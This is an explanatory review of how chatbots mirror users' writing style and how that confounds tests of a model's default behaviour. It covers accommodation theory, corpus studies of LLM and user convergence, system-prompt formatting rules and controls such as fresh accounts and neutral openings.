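# How style mirroring distorts measurement of a chatbot's default behaviour

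## What is a chatbot's default behaviour, and why does mirroring make it hard to measure?

A chatbot's default behaviour is the way it tends to respond when it has no information about the person writing to it. Researchers want to know it so they can compare models, and companies want to know it so they can check whether a new version behaves as they intended. Testers usually open a new chat, type something and read the reply. Style mirroring, in which one party's wording, tone, length or format moves towards the other's, complicates this test. Chatbots mirror the people who write to them, often from the first reply, so that reply partly reflects the tester's own style.

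Suppose two people test the same chatbot on the same afternoon to learn its normal tone. Each opens a new chat and asks for help with a weekend in Lisbon. One types in excited lower case, with two exclamation marks and a row of emoji. The other writes two complete sentences and says please. Both read their replies correctly, but the excited tester gets a cheerful one with emoji and reports that the chatbot is bubbly, while the formal tester gets a tidy itinerary and reports that it is reserved.

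The case is invented, but a real rule could have produced it. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, attaches written instructions to every conversation in its apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* shows that the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two models from autumn 2025, ruled out emoji unless the person asked for them or had used one in the message just before. The excited tester could therefore see emoji, while the formal tester would see none if the model obeyed. Anthropic's 2026 prompts for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 no longer contain the emoji rule. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French-language page that includes the English prompt, still has a similar rule against cursing unless the person asks for it or curses a lot themselves.

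### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot is a language model inside a product. The model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Every part of the text can shift the probabilities, so engineers say the reply is conditional on its context.

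In a consumer chat the context usually has four parts. At the top stands the system prompt, a block of instructions from the company that the app does not display. Next come any memories, which are notes that the product keeps about a user and adds to later conversations, along with any custom instructions the user has written. Then comes the conversation so far, and last the new message. With *s* for the system prompt, *m* for the memories and custom instructions, *h* for the history of the conversation and *x* for the new message, the model defines a probability distribution over replies:

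P(reply | *s*, *m*, *h*, *x*)

The bar means "given". A change to anything on its right can change the distribution.

Users see little of *s*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for its Claude apps. He found that the published text leaves out the descriptions the model also receives of its tools, such as image search and a search through past conversations.

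Memories belong to a user's account. A session is a single conversation, and a fresh session is one with no earlier turns, so its *h* is empty, but its *m* may contain memories. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), memory is on by default for individual Claude accounts, free and paid, and off by default for organisations.

People can also reach the same model in two ways. The app is the consumer product, with its system prompt, memory and settings. The API (application programming interface) lets programmers send text straight to the model, and most researchers use it. Anthropic states that its updates to the app's system prompt do not apply to the API. Two testers, one using the app and the other the API, may therefore both report on "Claude" even though the model received different text before their first messages.

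Settings also control how randomly a model chooses tokens. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, ran their models at a temperature of 0.4 with top-p at 0.8. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. A top-p of 0.8 limits the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 80 per cent. Both settings make replies more similar from one run to the next, but not identical. Consumer apps generally do not show these settings or let users change them.

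### A working definition

Companies use the word "default" to mean behaviour they intend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the maker of ChatGPT wants its models to behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A companion essay, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Under that approach, tone and style may shift on implicit cues from the user, but truthfulness and objectivity should shift only on an explicit instruction.

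By that standard, the bubbly and reserved replies about Lisbon could both be correct, since the company wants tone to follow the user. But a chatbot that changed its factual claims to suit the excited tester would break the specification. The specification can't replace measurement, because OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully match the document, which usually describes behaviour it is aiming for up to three months ahead.

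A tester needs a definition in terms of what the model does. The one used here is as follows: default behaviour is the distribution of replies that a chatbot gives to a stated set of openings when nothing about the user or earlier conversations is supplied. "Baseline" means the same thing. In symbols, the tester chooses openings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, gives each a weight *w*ᵢ (the weights add up to 1), leaves *m* and *h* empty, and takes the weighted average:

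D(reply) = Σ *w*ᵢ · P(reply | *s*, no memories, no history, *x*ᵢ)

Replies in the app also depend on the system prompt, so a default there belongs to a model together with its instructions on a given date. Two Claude prompts from the summer of 2026 give different instructions about lists. The June prompt for Claude Fable 5, reproduced in English on Anthropic's Russian-language page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), calls for reports in prose, without bullet points, unless the person asks for a list. The July prompt for Claude Opus 5 allows lists wherever the content has enough parts for them to help. If someone asked both models for a report and got prose from one and bullets from the other, they could not tell from the replies alone whether the models differed or only their instructions.

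The formula also includes the openings, because a chatbot needs a message to reply to and every message has some style. Whether the results from different openings amount to a single default is disputed. The definition does not settle this, and only requires testers to say which openings they used.

D is a distribution, and a single reply is one draw from it. If 30 per cent of a chatbot's replies to some opening contain an emoji, a tester who reads one reply has a 70 per cent chance of seeing none, and may well record that the chatbot does not use them. Sending the same opening in ten fresh sessions makes this kind of error much less likely, because the chance that none of the ten replies contains an emoji is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

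Repeating the same prompt many times does not remove the effect of mirroring. If an excited opening draws emoji 80 per cent of the time and a formal one 5 per cent, a thousand repeats of each will give two precise figures that still differ. Each figure is a sound estimate of P(reply | *s*, *x*) for one particular *x*, but a tester who reports it as the chatbot's general tone is making a mistake.

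### Mirroring runs both ways

The chatbot's movement towards the user's style is better documented than the reverse. Blevins and colleagues had sixteen open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families continue existing dialogues. The models converged strongly on the style of the preceding text, in many cases more than the humans whose lines they replaced. The researchers suspect the cause is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Many of those documents have a single author and keep one style throughout, so a model that predicts them well will tend to continue in whatever style it finds. Companies add to this when they instruct the model to mirror users in its system prompt, as Anthropic did with emoji.

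Mirroring is easy to confuse with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) distinguish the two in *Characterizing the spiral*, a psychiatric review of how chatbots might contribute to delusions. They say a chatbot could copy a user's words and sentence structure without endorsing anything the user believes. For example, it could match a user's cheerful, lower-case style while telling them that they have the wrong dates.

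Users may also move towards the chatbot's style, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Augustin and colleagues summarise an analysis of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which the chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message and users adapted to the chatbot more gradually. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment with short task-focused chats, found no clear sign that users took on the chatbot's style. A slow effect would fit both results, since it would have little time to appear in a short chat.

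If the tester and the chatbot mirror each other, they form a feedback loop. The tester sends a slightly warm message, the chatbot replies more warmly, and the tester's next message becomes warmer too. After ten turns, a reader can't tell from the transcript alone how much of the warmth the chatbot would have shown to a stranger.

The loop could also run between sessions. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may have picked up its phrases or its habit of breaking everything into headed lists. If they write this way in a new chat, their first message will already resemble the model's own output. This depends on users keeping such habits after a conversation ends, which an experiment on brief chats is not designed to detect.

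### Where the idea comes from

Research on people is much older. In 1973 the social psychologist Howard Giles argued that speakers adjust their style to the person they are talking to. According to Harwood, Gasiorek and colleagues (2019) in *Language, Communication, and Intergroup Relations*, the dominant schools in sociolinguistics and psychology had treated such shifts as "noise", a respondent's error that the researcher should ignore. Giles studied the shifts themselves. A chatbot tester who attributes the difference between the two Lisbon replies to random variation is likewise discarding a systematic effect.

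Giles's idea became speech accommodation theory and, from 1987, communication accommodation theory, as its scope widened beyond speech. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) defines its main terms. Convergence means adapting to become more similar to the other person, divergence means accentuating the differences, and maintenance means keeping one's own style whatever the other person does. People converge to be liked or understood. They diverge to mark a group identity, or sometimes for a practical purpose, as when a therapist changes how much they talk so that the patient will talk more. The theory is still in use, and its questions include how the other person responds (Giles, Markowitz and Clementson, 2025, *New directions for, and panaceas arising from, Communication Accommodation Theory*).

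These motives do not obviously apply to chatbots. Blevins and colleagues use the theory's terms and some of its measures, but warn that similar behaviour in people and models need not have similar causes.

Researchers count words rather than just ask people whether they matched each other's style, because speakers can misjudge this. Gallois and colleagues describe a 1982 study of conversations between people of unequal status. The higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Measurements showed the pairs moving apart, but the speakers believed they were converging. The lower-status speakers had adapted to a stereotype of how high-status people talk.

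Research on language style matching came to rely on counting by computer. *Linguistic style matching in social interaction* (Niederhoffer and Pennebaker, 2002) used text analysis on natural conversations and found that pairs matched each other's style both over the whole conversation and from turn to turn. In a University of Texas at Austin news release, *What Mimicking One's Language Style May Mean About the Relationship* (2010), the psychologist James Pennebaker says that two people usually begin talking alike within seconds, and that readers and filmgoers come away talking like the author or the main characters. If he is right, people can absorb a style from text alone, without any back-and-forth.

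Work of this kind concentrates on function words: pronouns, articles, prepositions, negations and similar words, which reflect style more than topic. For each type of word, the standard score compares the rate *a* in one person's text with the rate *b* in the other's:

score = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

If articles make up 8 per cent of one text and 12 per cent of the other, the score is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. Equal rates give 1, and the score is 0 if only one text uses articles. Two people who have never spoken can score well just because both write ordinary English, so Blevins and colleagues, who apply the formula to chatbots, check each result against randomly chosen lines from other conversations.

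### Confounds and the two usual controls

A confound is something that varies along with the quantity a researcher wants to measure, so that the researcher mistakes one for the other. In the Lisbon case, the confound is the testers' own writing. If the two testers had tried different chatbots, the confound would have done more harm, because they would have reported a difference in their own writing as a difference between the products. Memories and custom instructions can also be confounds, since they too differ from tester to tester.

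Testers commonly use two controls, a fresh account and a neutral opening. A fresh account is a new account with no chat history, saved memories or custom instructions. It is meant to empty *m*, and a fresh session on it has an empty *h*. A neutral opening, which applies to *x*, is a first message written to reveal as little as possible about the tester's style, views or wishes. Using both, the two Lisbon testers would each register a new account and paste in the same plain sentence. In the app, the company's system prompt would still come before that sentence.

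## How strongly do chatbots copy the style of the person writing to them?

Chatbots match the style of the text they are answering more closely than chance would explain, and on several measures more closely than people do. The size of the effect depends heavily on what a researcher counts. Shared nouns show the largest effect, but two people discussing the same subject will share nouns whatever their style. Function words show a smaller effect that is somewhat easier to trust.

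### Replacing one speaker in a human conversation

The sixteen-model experiment by Blevins and colleagues used three sets of conversations between people: 707 everyday dialogues from DailyDialog (a collection of English-learning material), 1,000 film dialogues, and 1,000 interviews from NPR, the American radio network. From the sixth turn onwards, a model replaced one of the two speakers. It received the conversation so far and an instruction to continue it, with a limit of 40 tokens per reply.

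The researchers compared each model turn with two other lines. One was the original speaker's line at the same point, which shows how much a person matched the other speaker there. The other was a random line from the same collection, which shows how alike unrelated turns are by chance.

They measured four features. For length and function words, they used the standard style-matching score, where 1 is a perfect match. A 30-word reply to a 10-word turn gets a length score of 1 − 20/40, or 0.5, while a 12-word reply gets 1 − 2/22, or 0.91. For names, they measured the overlap in proper nouns between the two turns. For new words, they measured the share of words in the reply that did not appear in the previous turn, so a lower figure means more copying.

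The table shows the share of the 48 combinations (16 models, three collections) in which the model matched the previous turn significantly more than the comparison line did.

| Feature | More than the random line | More than the original human line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
| Names | 100% | 35% |
| New words | 85% | 79% |
| Function words, by type | 38% to 88% | 10% to 56% |

The last row gives ranges because the researchers tested nine types of function word separately. Models scored above the random line most often on personal pronouns and least often on conjunctions. Their average score across all nine types was above it in 44 of the 48 combinations.

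The percentages in the length row may be based on the wrong numbers. Blevins and colleagues report identical length scores for the film dialogues and the radio interviews, to five decimal places, for all sixteen models. Turns in the interviews are more than four times as long as those in the film dialogues, so one of the two columns is almost certainly a copying error.

These percentages show only how often models copied more, but the DailyDialog scores for new words give an idea of how much more. In a random line, 79 per cent of the words were new compared with the previous turn, against 76 per cent in the original human reply and 68 per cent in the reply from the largest pretrained Llama model. The person therefore reused only slightly more of the other speaker's words than a random line did, while the model reused considerably more.

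Eight of the sixteen models had only been through pretraining. The other eight were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, as consumer chatbots are. On most measures, the instruction-tuned models copied less. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used 76 per cent new words on DailyDialog, like the human speakers, while its pretrained version used 69 per cent. The exception was names, where the same instruction-tuned model had an overlap of 6.7 per cent with the previous turn, against 2.0 per cent for the pretrained version and 1.5 per cent for people.

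Larger models also tended to copy slightly less on length, function words and names, but none of the correlations between size and copying was statistically significant.

Some of the apparent copying comes from the matching score itself, which counts two turns as alike when both lack a feature. Only about 27 per cent of the human turns contained a quantifier (a word such as "some" or "many"). The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous turn had one. Blevins and colleagues conclude that part of the model's high score came from using quantifiers less often.

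The set-up also differs from a real chat because each model was continuing an existing character, whereas a chatbot in a fresh session has no earlier lines of its own to continue. When the researchers compared a model's first line with all five earlier turns, the line was more like those of the speaker the model had replaced than those of the speaker it was answering, on most measures. People showed the same pattern.

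### Scores from real ChatGPT conversations

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a collection of about one million that users had agreed to share. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, both from 2023. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish.

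The matching score gives one number for a pair of turns and cannot show who adapted to whom. Blevins therefore used a convergence score with a direction:

score = P(feature in reply, given feature in message) − P(feature in reply)

For example, if 40 out of 100 chatbot replies contain a negation, such as "not" or "never", the second term is 0.40. If 20 of the 100 replies answer a message that contains a negation, and 12 of those 20 contain one too, the first term is 0.60. The score is the first term minus the second, or 0.20. A score of zero would mean that a negation in the message made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the chatbot was less likely to use a negation when the message contained one.

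Blevins calculated this for ChatGPT's replies to users and for users' replies to ChatGPT. For comparison, Blevins scored two English collections of conversations between people: DailyDialog, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system.

| Who is replying (English) | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
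| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.103 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapted to each other. ChatGPT adapted to its users more, about twice as much on function words and three times as much on nouns. It also scored higher than users in the other seven languages. Its average for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, and was roughly double the users' average or more in every language.

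Negations account for about a third of the English gap. ChatGPT scored 0.213 on them and users scored 0.081. Without negations, the averages over the other eight types of function word fall to about 0.050 for ChatGPT and 0.029 for users, which narrows the gap from 0.033 to 0.021.

Reply length can distort these scores in either direction. The score only measures whether a feature appears at all, and a long reply will nearly always contain a preposition. If 97 per cent of a chatbot's replies contain one, its score for prepositions can't exceed 0.03, however closely it copies. ChatGPT's low score of 0.022 for prepositions may therefore reflect the length of its replies more than weak mirroring.

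Length can also produce a high score without any copying of words. Suppose half of all messages are long and half are short, and the chatbot gives long replies to long messages and short replies to short ones. Suppose also that 80 per cent of long texts and 20 per cent of short texts contain a negation. Half of all replies then contain a negation, but the share rises to 68 per cent among replies to messages that contain one, because most of those messages are long. The score is the difference, 0.18, which is close to ChatGPT's real score for negations, even though this imaginary chatbot matches only length.

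*Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) examined transcripts of US Supreme Court hearings and discussions between Wikipedia editors. The link between one speaker's function words and the next speaker's became much weaker once the analysis accounted for the length of their remarks, and in one comparison five of the eight features no longer showed a clear link. Matching someone's length is also style mirroring, but a tester who wants to know whether a chatbot picks up negations needs to measure length and negations separately.

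### How much of the noun result is staying on topic?

The noun score is the hardest result in the ChatGPT study to interpret as style, although it looks like the strongest evidence. Blevins counted the 100 most common nouns in each language and, where a suitable dictionary database existed, kept only nouns with at least one synonym, in order to count words that a speaker had chosen over an alternative. But the English list includes "code", "file", "function" and "error". If someone asks why their Python function returns an error, any useful reply will probably contain both "function" and "error", and "function" has no natural substitute there.

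A shared topic can produce a high score even when neither side copies the other. Suppose one conversation in ten is about programming, and the word "code" appears in 90 per cent of messages and 90 per cent of replies in those conversations, and nowhere else. Then 9 per cent of all replies contain "code", compared with 90 per cent of replies to messages that contain it. The score is the difference between these two rates, 0.81.

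Topic also raises the scores for users and for human pairs, so it doesn't by itself explain why ChatGPT scores three times as high. Reply length probably explains some of the difference, because a six-paragraph answer about a file has many more chances to contain the word "file" than a one-line question. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports a similar effect in a game where AI agents describe objects to each other. Pairs of agents shared nearly six times as many descriptive phrases as pairs of people. The study attributes this to the agents' longer turns, which averaged about 59 tokens, compared with about 7 for people.

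The published scores do not show how much of the 0.442 comes from each of topic, length and copied word choice. The function-word scores measure style better because they depend less on topic.

Another test compares grammar, which depends less on subject matter. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) reanalysed the DailyDialog replies from the sixteen-model experiment, using a parser to break each sentence into grammatical rules, such as the rule that a noun phrase can consist of an article followed by a noun. Eberstadt then counted how many of the rules in the human's turn reappeared in the reply.

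All sixteen models reused more grammatical rules from the turn they were answering than from an unrelated turn. The largest Gemma model reused 14 per cent of the rules before instruction tuning and 23 per cent after it, and every instruction-tuned model reused more than the human speaker had. This doesn't necessarily mean that instruction tuning made the models more inclined to copy, because instruction-tuned models also wrote replies with more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to repeat something.

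The result reversed when Eberstadt compared replies containing the same number of grammar rules. Instruction-tuned models, the kind behind consumer chatbots, then had about 40 per cent lower odds of reusing a rule than pretrained models, which had roughly twice the odds of the human speakers. Five of the eight instruction-tuned models were modestly above the human level, and the other three did not differ detectably from it. Much of the instruction-tuned models' excess copying of grammar therefore came from writing longer replies.

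Even this comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of topic, because the reply shares a subject with the real previous turn but not with the unrelated one. Eberstadt warns that similarity can come from echoing the subject as well as from adapting to the speaker. Grammar and vocabulary are also hard to separate. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) found that when models repeated the structure of an earlier sentence, they also repeated more of its words and meaning.

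### The same request in different voices

A cleaner way to separate style from topic is to keep the request the same and change only how the user writes it. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) did this with 300 requests. A language model rewrote each one in the voices of 12 invented users, whose writing differed in features such as capitalisation, typing errors and message length. The researchers then checked whether the replies to a given request changed with the voice. They report correlations, where 0 means no relationship between a feature of the message and the same feature of the reply, and 1 means a perfect correlation.

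Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, mirrored users' style only weakly. The correlation was 0.18 for formality, 0.12 for emoji and −0.06 for length, which is close to zero. The model put emoji in only about one reply in a thousand, so its emoji use could hardly vary with the user's.

Doan and colleagues also trained two copies of Apertus, an open Swiss model of similar size. They trained one on ordinary chatbot conversations and the other on the same conversations after a model had rewritten the user's messages in many styles and written new replies to suit each user. They then sent both copies the 300 requests in all 12 voices.

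| Measure | Ordinary conversations | Restyled conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Formality correlation | 0.378 | 0.463 |
| Emoji mirroring | 0.125 | 0.392 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reply to the plain request | 0.829 | 0.826 |

The second copy matched emoji about three times as strongly, while the meaning of its replies stayed as stable as before. Two models with the same design and size can therefore differ a great deal in how much they mirror. Both copies mirrored formality when the request was held fixed, so the topic can't explain the effect. The rewritten training messages contained more emoji than real users send, so the emoji figure may not carry over to everyday chats.

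None of this evidence covers the leading chatbots of late 2026. Doan and colleagues tested small open models, and no published study appears to apply either of the Blevins methods to a frontier model from this year. The nearest evidence comes from slightly older models in more specialised settings. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) measured whether a model's contributions to a shared story followed the emotional tone of the person's. The average correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4.1 over 18 stories and 0.20 for Claude over 20, with wide variation between stories. Topic is a problem here too, because a sad turn in the plot calls for a sad continuation whoever is writing. Recent models also pick up formatting and wording from each other when two of them converse, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

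The numbers from 2023 to 2025 are therefore a reason to expect mirroring in a current chatbot, but testers can't use them to correct for it. A tester who wants to know how strongly a particular model mirrors has to measure that model, and can do so with the fixed-request method.

### What causes the mirroring?

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for mirroring. Blevins and colleagues favour prediction from context, which models learn in pretraining. The other is preference training, in which people compare replies and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people like replies that sound like their own writing, this training would reward mirroring.

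*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) suggests that human feedback could push models towards the user's own expressions. Some evaluators do favour replies that match the user's style. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likeable a model's replies are, includes a user who has just watched a comedy and writes "lmao". Its scoring guide gives top marks to a reply full of slang and a poor mark to a formal one. A model trained to score well on such a guide would learn to mirror, though the guide doesn't show that any company trains its chatbot this way.

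The best evidence on whether mirroring comes from prediction from context or from preference training is the comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. Pretrained models have had no preference training, yet they copied strongly in the dialogue experiment, so prediction from context must be enough to produce mirroring. Instruction-tuned models mirrored less than pretrained ones on most of the features that Blevins and colleagues measured. Eberstadt found the same for grammar once the amount of structure in the reply was equal. These results count against preference training as the main source, because instruction-tuned models should then mirror more.

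By other measures, instruction-tuned models matched the previous turn more closely than pretrained models did. They repeated more names, and in all eight of Eberstadt's pairs they stayed closer to its meaning. Instruction tuning plausibly makes a model stick more closely to the content of the user's message and less closely to its style. Eberstadt suggests that such training may favour replies that engage directly with the latest message, but the data cannot confirm this.

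Doan and colleagues' experiment shows that later training can also strengthen style mirroring, since their two copies of Apertus began from the same pretrained model. But they trained the copies on example replies rather than people's preferences. Comparing the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama with the pretrained versions can't isolate preference training either, because their makers combine several kinds of later training. Blevins leaves the question open for ChatGPT for the same reason.

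Researchers could directly test how each stage of training affects mirroring by saving a copy of one model after each stage and sending every copy the same requests written in different styles. A jump in mirroring after preference training would show that this stage adds to it. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that pretraining is enough to produce mirroring and that later training can raise or lower it, depending on the feature and the training data.

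### When the user contradicts the system prompt

Models that match a user's words may still fail to adjust to who the user seems to be. An exploratory test gave models a system prompt that misdescribed the user. For example, the prompt might describe a young child, while another language model played the user and wrote like an adult. The user never explicitly corrected the description, so the model had to infer the mismatch from the user's messages.

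In an early version of the test, built around a word-guessing game, the models almost never adapted. In a later version that used open conversations, Llama 3.3 70B generally kept to the system prompt throughout. DeepSeek v4 Pro, a larger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, behaved less consistently. In one conversation, the supposed child discussed investments, maternity leave and a fall in household income. The model wrote in its reasoning that these were complex adult matters, but that it would keep explaining them in a child's terms.

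The test covered only 16 scenarios for Llama and seven for DeepSeek, each run once in the basic set-up. The models that scored the conversations also made mistakes, sometimes counting following a direct request as adaptation. Still, the examples show that instructions in the system prompt can outweigh strong evidence in the user's messages. DeepSeek adapted most clearly when the prompt had misstated the user's expertise, but in those conversations the user had usually asked for more advanced or simpler material. A model can answer such a request without mirroring the user's style.

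## Do users also come to write like the chatbot, and which side moves first?

When a user and a chatbot write alike, the transcript alone doesn't show which of them adapted to the other. One user writes short, chatty messages from the start, and the chatbot copies them. Another starts formally and becomes more casual after reading a few relaxed replies. By the tenth turn, the two conversations may look the same.

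A user's message may resemble the chatbot's previous reply without the user having adapted to the chatbot. If the chatbot has already adapted to this user, its replies will resemble the user's next message even if the user's style never changes. Blevins and colleagues avoided this problem because the human lines in their dialogues were already fixed. In a live chat both sides can adapt, so researchers have to measure both.

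### Separating the user's movement from the chatbot's

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, measured style mirroring in both directions across 1,319 English WildChat conversations between users and GPT-4o. Each conversation contained at least five messages from the user and five from the chatbot.

The researchers first measured how often each message used ten groups of words, including articles, prepositions, negations, "I" and "me", and "you". They then compared messages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two messages use these groups in the same proportions and 0 when they have no group in common. If there were only two groups, a message with four uses of "I" and three articles per hundred words would score 1 against a message with eight uses of "I" and six articles. It would score 0.6 against a message with no "I" and five articles.

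Chen and colleagues then compared each message with two others. For example, they calculated how similar a user's fifth message was to the chatbot's fourth reply, which the user had just read, and to a random GPT-4o reply from someone else's conversation. Subtracting the second score from the first removes the resemblance that any user has to any GPT-4o reply and leaves the similarity specific to that conversation. They did the same for the chatbot, comparing its fifth reply with the user's fifth message and with a random message from another user.

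A statistical model combined the scores from all the conversations:

similarity = β₀ + β₁ · own + β₂ · turn + β₃ · own · turn

Here "own" is 1 for a comparison with the real partner and 0 for a comparison with a random one. β₁ is the average gap in similarity between the two. β₂ shows whether similarity to random partners changes as a conversation goes on, and β₃ shows whether the gap widens or narrows.

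| | Chatbot replying to user | User replying to chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the chatbot's first reply | 0.171 | – |
| Average gap over the next ten turns | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| Change in the gap per turn | 0.0002 (no detectable trend) | 0.004 |

The chatbot moved first. Its gap was widest in its first reply, after only one message from the user, and then settled at a lower level.

The users' average gap of 0.037 does not prove that they changed their style, because GPT-4o had already adapted to each user and its replies would resemble that user's later messages anyway. The widening of the users' gap is better evidence. Growing adaptation by the chatbot can't explain it, because the chatbot's gap stayed level over the same ten turns. At 0.004 per turn, the users' gap would rise from roughly 0.02 to 0.05, still below the chatbot's average.

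Only two of the ten word groups account for the widening: "you" and its forms, and first-person singular pronouns such as "I". GPT-4o uses "I" rarely and "you" moderately often, and users moved slightly towards that pattern. Over nine turns, the gap between users' and the chatbot's rates of "you" narrowed by about 0.7 words per hundred, relative to random pairs. The widening appeared mainly in conversations that the researchers could not classify by keyword, such as casual chat, role-play and translation. Conversations about coding or factual questions did not show it.

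The trend is also somewhat fragile. Chen and colleagues found significant widening with each of ten different sets of random comparisons, but an earlier version of their analysis gave an estimate of 0.002 per turn, which narrowly missed significance. When they left out the first of the ten turns, the estimate fell to about 0.002 and was no longer significant.

This method would miss users picking up GPT-4o's general style, because they would become more like all GPT-4o replies, including the random ones, and the gap would stay the same. That change would show up in β₂ instead. β₂ was close to zero, so users did not drift detectably towards GPT-4o's general style over these ten turns either.

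Averages are also a poor guide to any one user. Similarity to the chatbot rose over the ten turns in 50.2 per cent of conversations and fell or stayed level in the rest. A tester who has a long chat with a model is about as likely to move towards its style as not.

### A new chat does not avoid mirroring

Testers often open a new chat for each question so that earlier turns can't influence the reply. This removes any drift that builds up during a conversation, but testers then read only first replies, where Chen and colleagues measured the widest gap. However, much of that 0.171 gap may come from things other than style.

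Shared subject matter accounts for some of the gap. The researchers did not match their random comparisons by topic, so they might compare a reply about Python with a message asking for a love poem. Those two topics call for different mixes of function words, whoever is writing. The gap averaged over the ten later turns was largest for prepositions and articles, which Chen and colleagues regard as dependent on topic. The users' gap was also about three times as large in coding conversations (0.055) as in unclassified ones (0.018). The researchers did not publish the first-reply gap by topic.

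Pasted text might explain why the gap fell from 0.171 to 0.068. A constant overlap in topic can't, because it would raise the gap equally in every turn. The median user message in these conversations had 18 words, but the mean was 324 because some people pasted in very long texts. If someone opens by pasting an essay and asking for corrections, the reply will repeat most of the essay, including its function words. A follow-up such as "make it shorter" gives the chatbot much less to repeat.

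The choice of random comparisons could add to this effect. Chen and colleagues drew the random user message from any point in another conversation, so they usually compared a first reply with a follow-up. If openings tend to be longer than follow-ups, a first reply will look more like its own opening than like a random message, even if the chatbot ignores style. A fairer test would remove pasted text, then compare each first reply with other users' openings of similar length on the same topic. The researchers add that some users may have set custom instructions or memories that are missing from the data, which could also widen the first gap.

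Other evidence shows that some first-reply mirroring is real. In Doan and colleagues' fixed-request test, the formality of the user's wording carried over into the reply even with no earlier conversation. The test used small open models, so it can't establish how much of GPT-4o's 0.171 is style, but it supports the conclusion that opening a new chat doesn't remove mirroring. The claim that mirroring is strongest in the first reply is plausible but less certain.

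### Does mirroring grow as a conversation goes on?

Blevins also looked for trends over turns in WildChat and found no consistent one. Of 32 combinations of language, side and kind of word, ten had a significant trend, and only five of those passed a stricter test. The directions varied too. In Russian, both sides converged more on function words as conversations went on, while in Portuguese both converged less.

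This result can be compatible with the slow movement that Chen and colleagues found among users, because the two studies measure different things. Blevins's score measures how strongly a speaker responds to the previous turn, while Chen and colleagues measure how similar the two speakers have become. For example, if a user starts at two uses of "you" per hundred words, the model stays at six, and each user message closes a quarter of the remaining gap, the user's rate rises from 2 to 3, then 3.75, then 4.3. The user responds equally strongly each time, so a measure of response stays flat while a measure of similarity rises. Blevins also notes that steady coordination can add up to growing similarity.

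Blevins's score would also miss much of the change in pronouns, because it groups all personal pronouns together and records only whether a message contains any. A user who switched from "I" to "you", or wrote "you" twice instead of once, would get the same score as before.

Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, used a third measure and found a different pattern in 15,881 longer WildChat conversations with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini. They averaged four similarity scores for neighbouring turns, covering vocabulary, function words, politeness markers and emotional tone. Similarity fell steeply in the first 10 to 20 per cent of a conversation. It then levelled off in conversations between people but kept falling in those with ChatGPT, more on the chatbot's side than on the user's.

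The early fall is consistent with a strong first response that then weakens. But Mitiaeva and Xiao did not subtract the similarity of random pairs, so the fall could also come from follow-up messages that share fewer words with the replies. They found no trend among users for function words alone. None of the three studies found a general tendency for chatbots to mirror more as a conversation continues.

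The studies also disagree about how users compare with people talking to each other. Blevins found little difference. Chen and colleagues applied their method to 500 telephone conversations and found that speakers were 0.031 less similar to their own partner than to random speakers. But in phone calls one person often tells a story while the other says "uh-huh", and the typical turn in these calls was 11 words long. Comparing them with typed chats mixes the effect of talking to a machine with the effect of speaking instead of writing.

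### What users change, and when

Some of the change in users' writing happens before the chatbot has replied. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with those sent to a chatbot, at the early stage when the service works out what the customer wants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness, 5.3 per cent higher for grammar and 1.4 per cent higher for variety of vocabulary. There was no detectable difference in how informative, clear or emotional the messages were.

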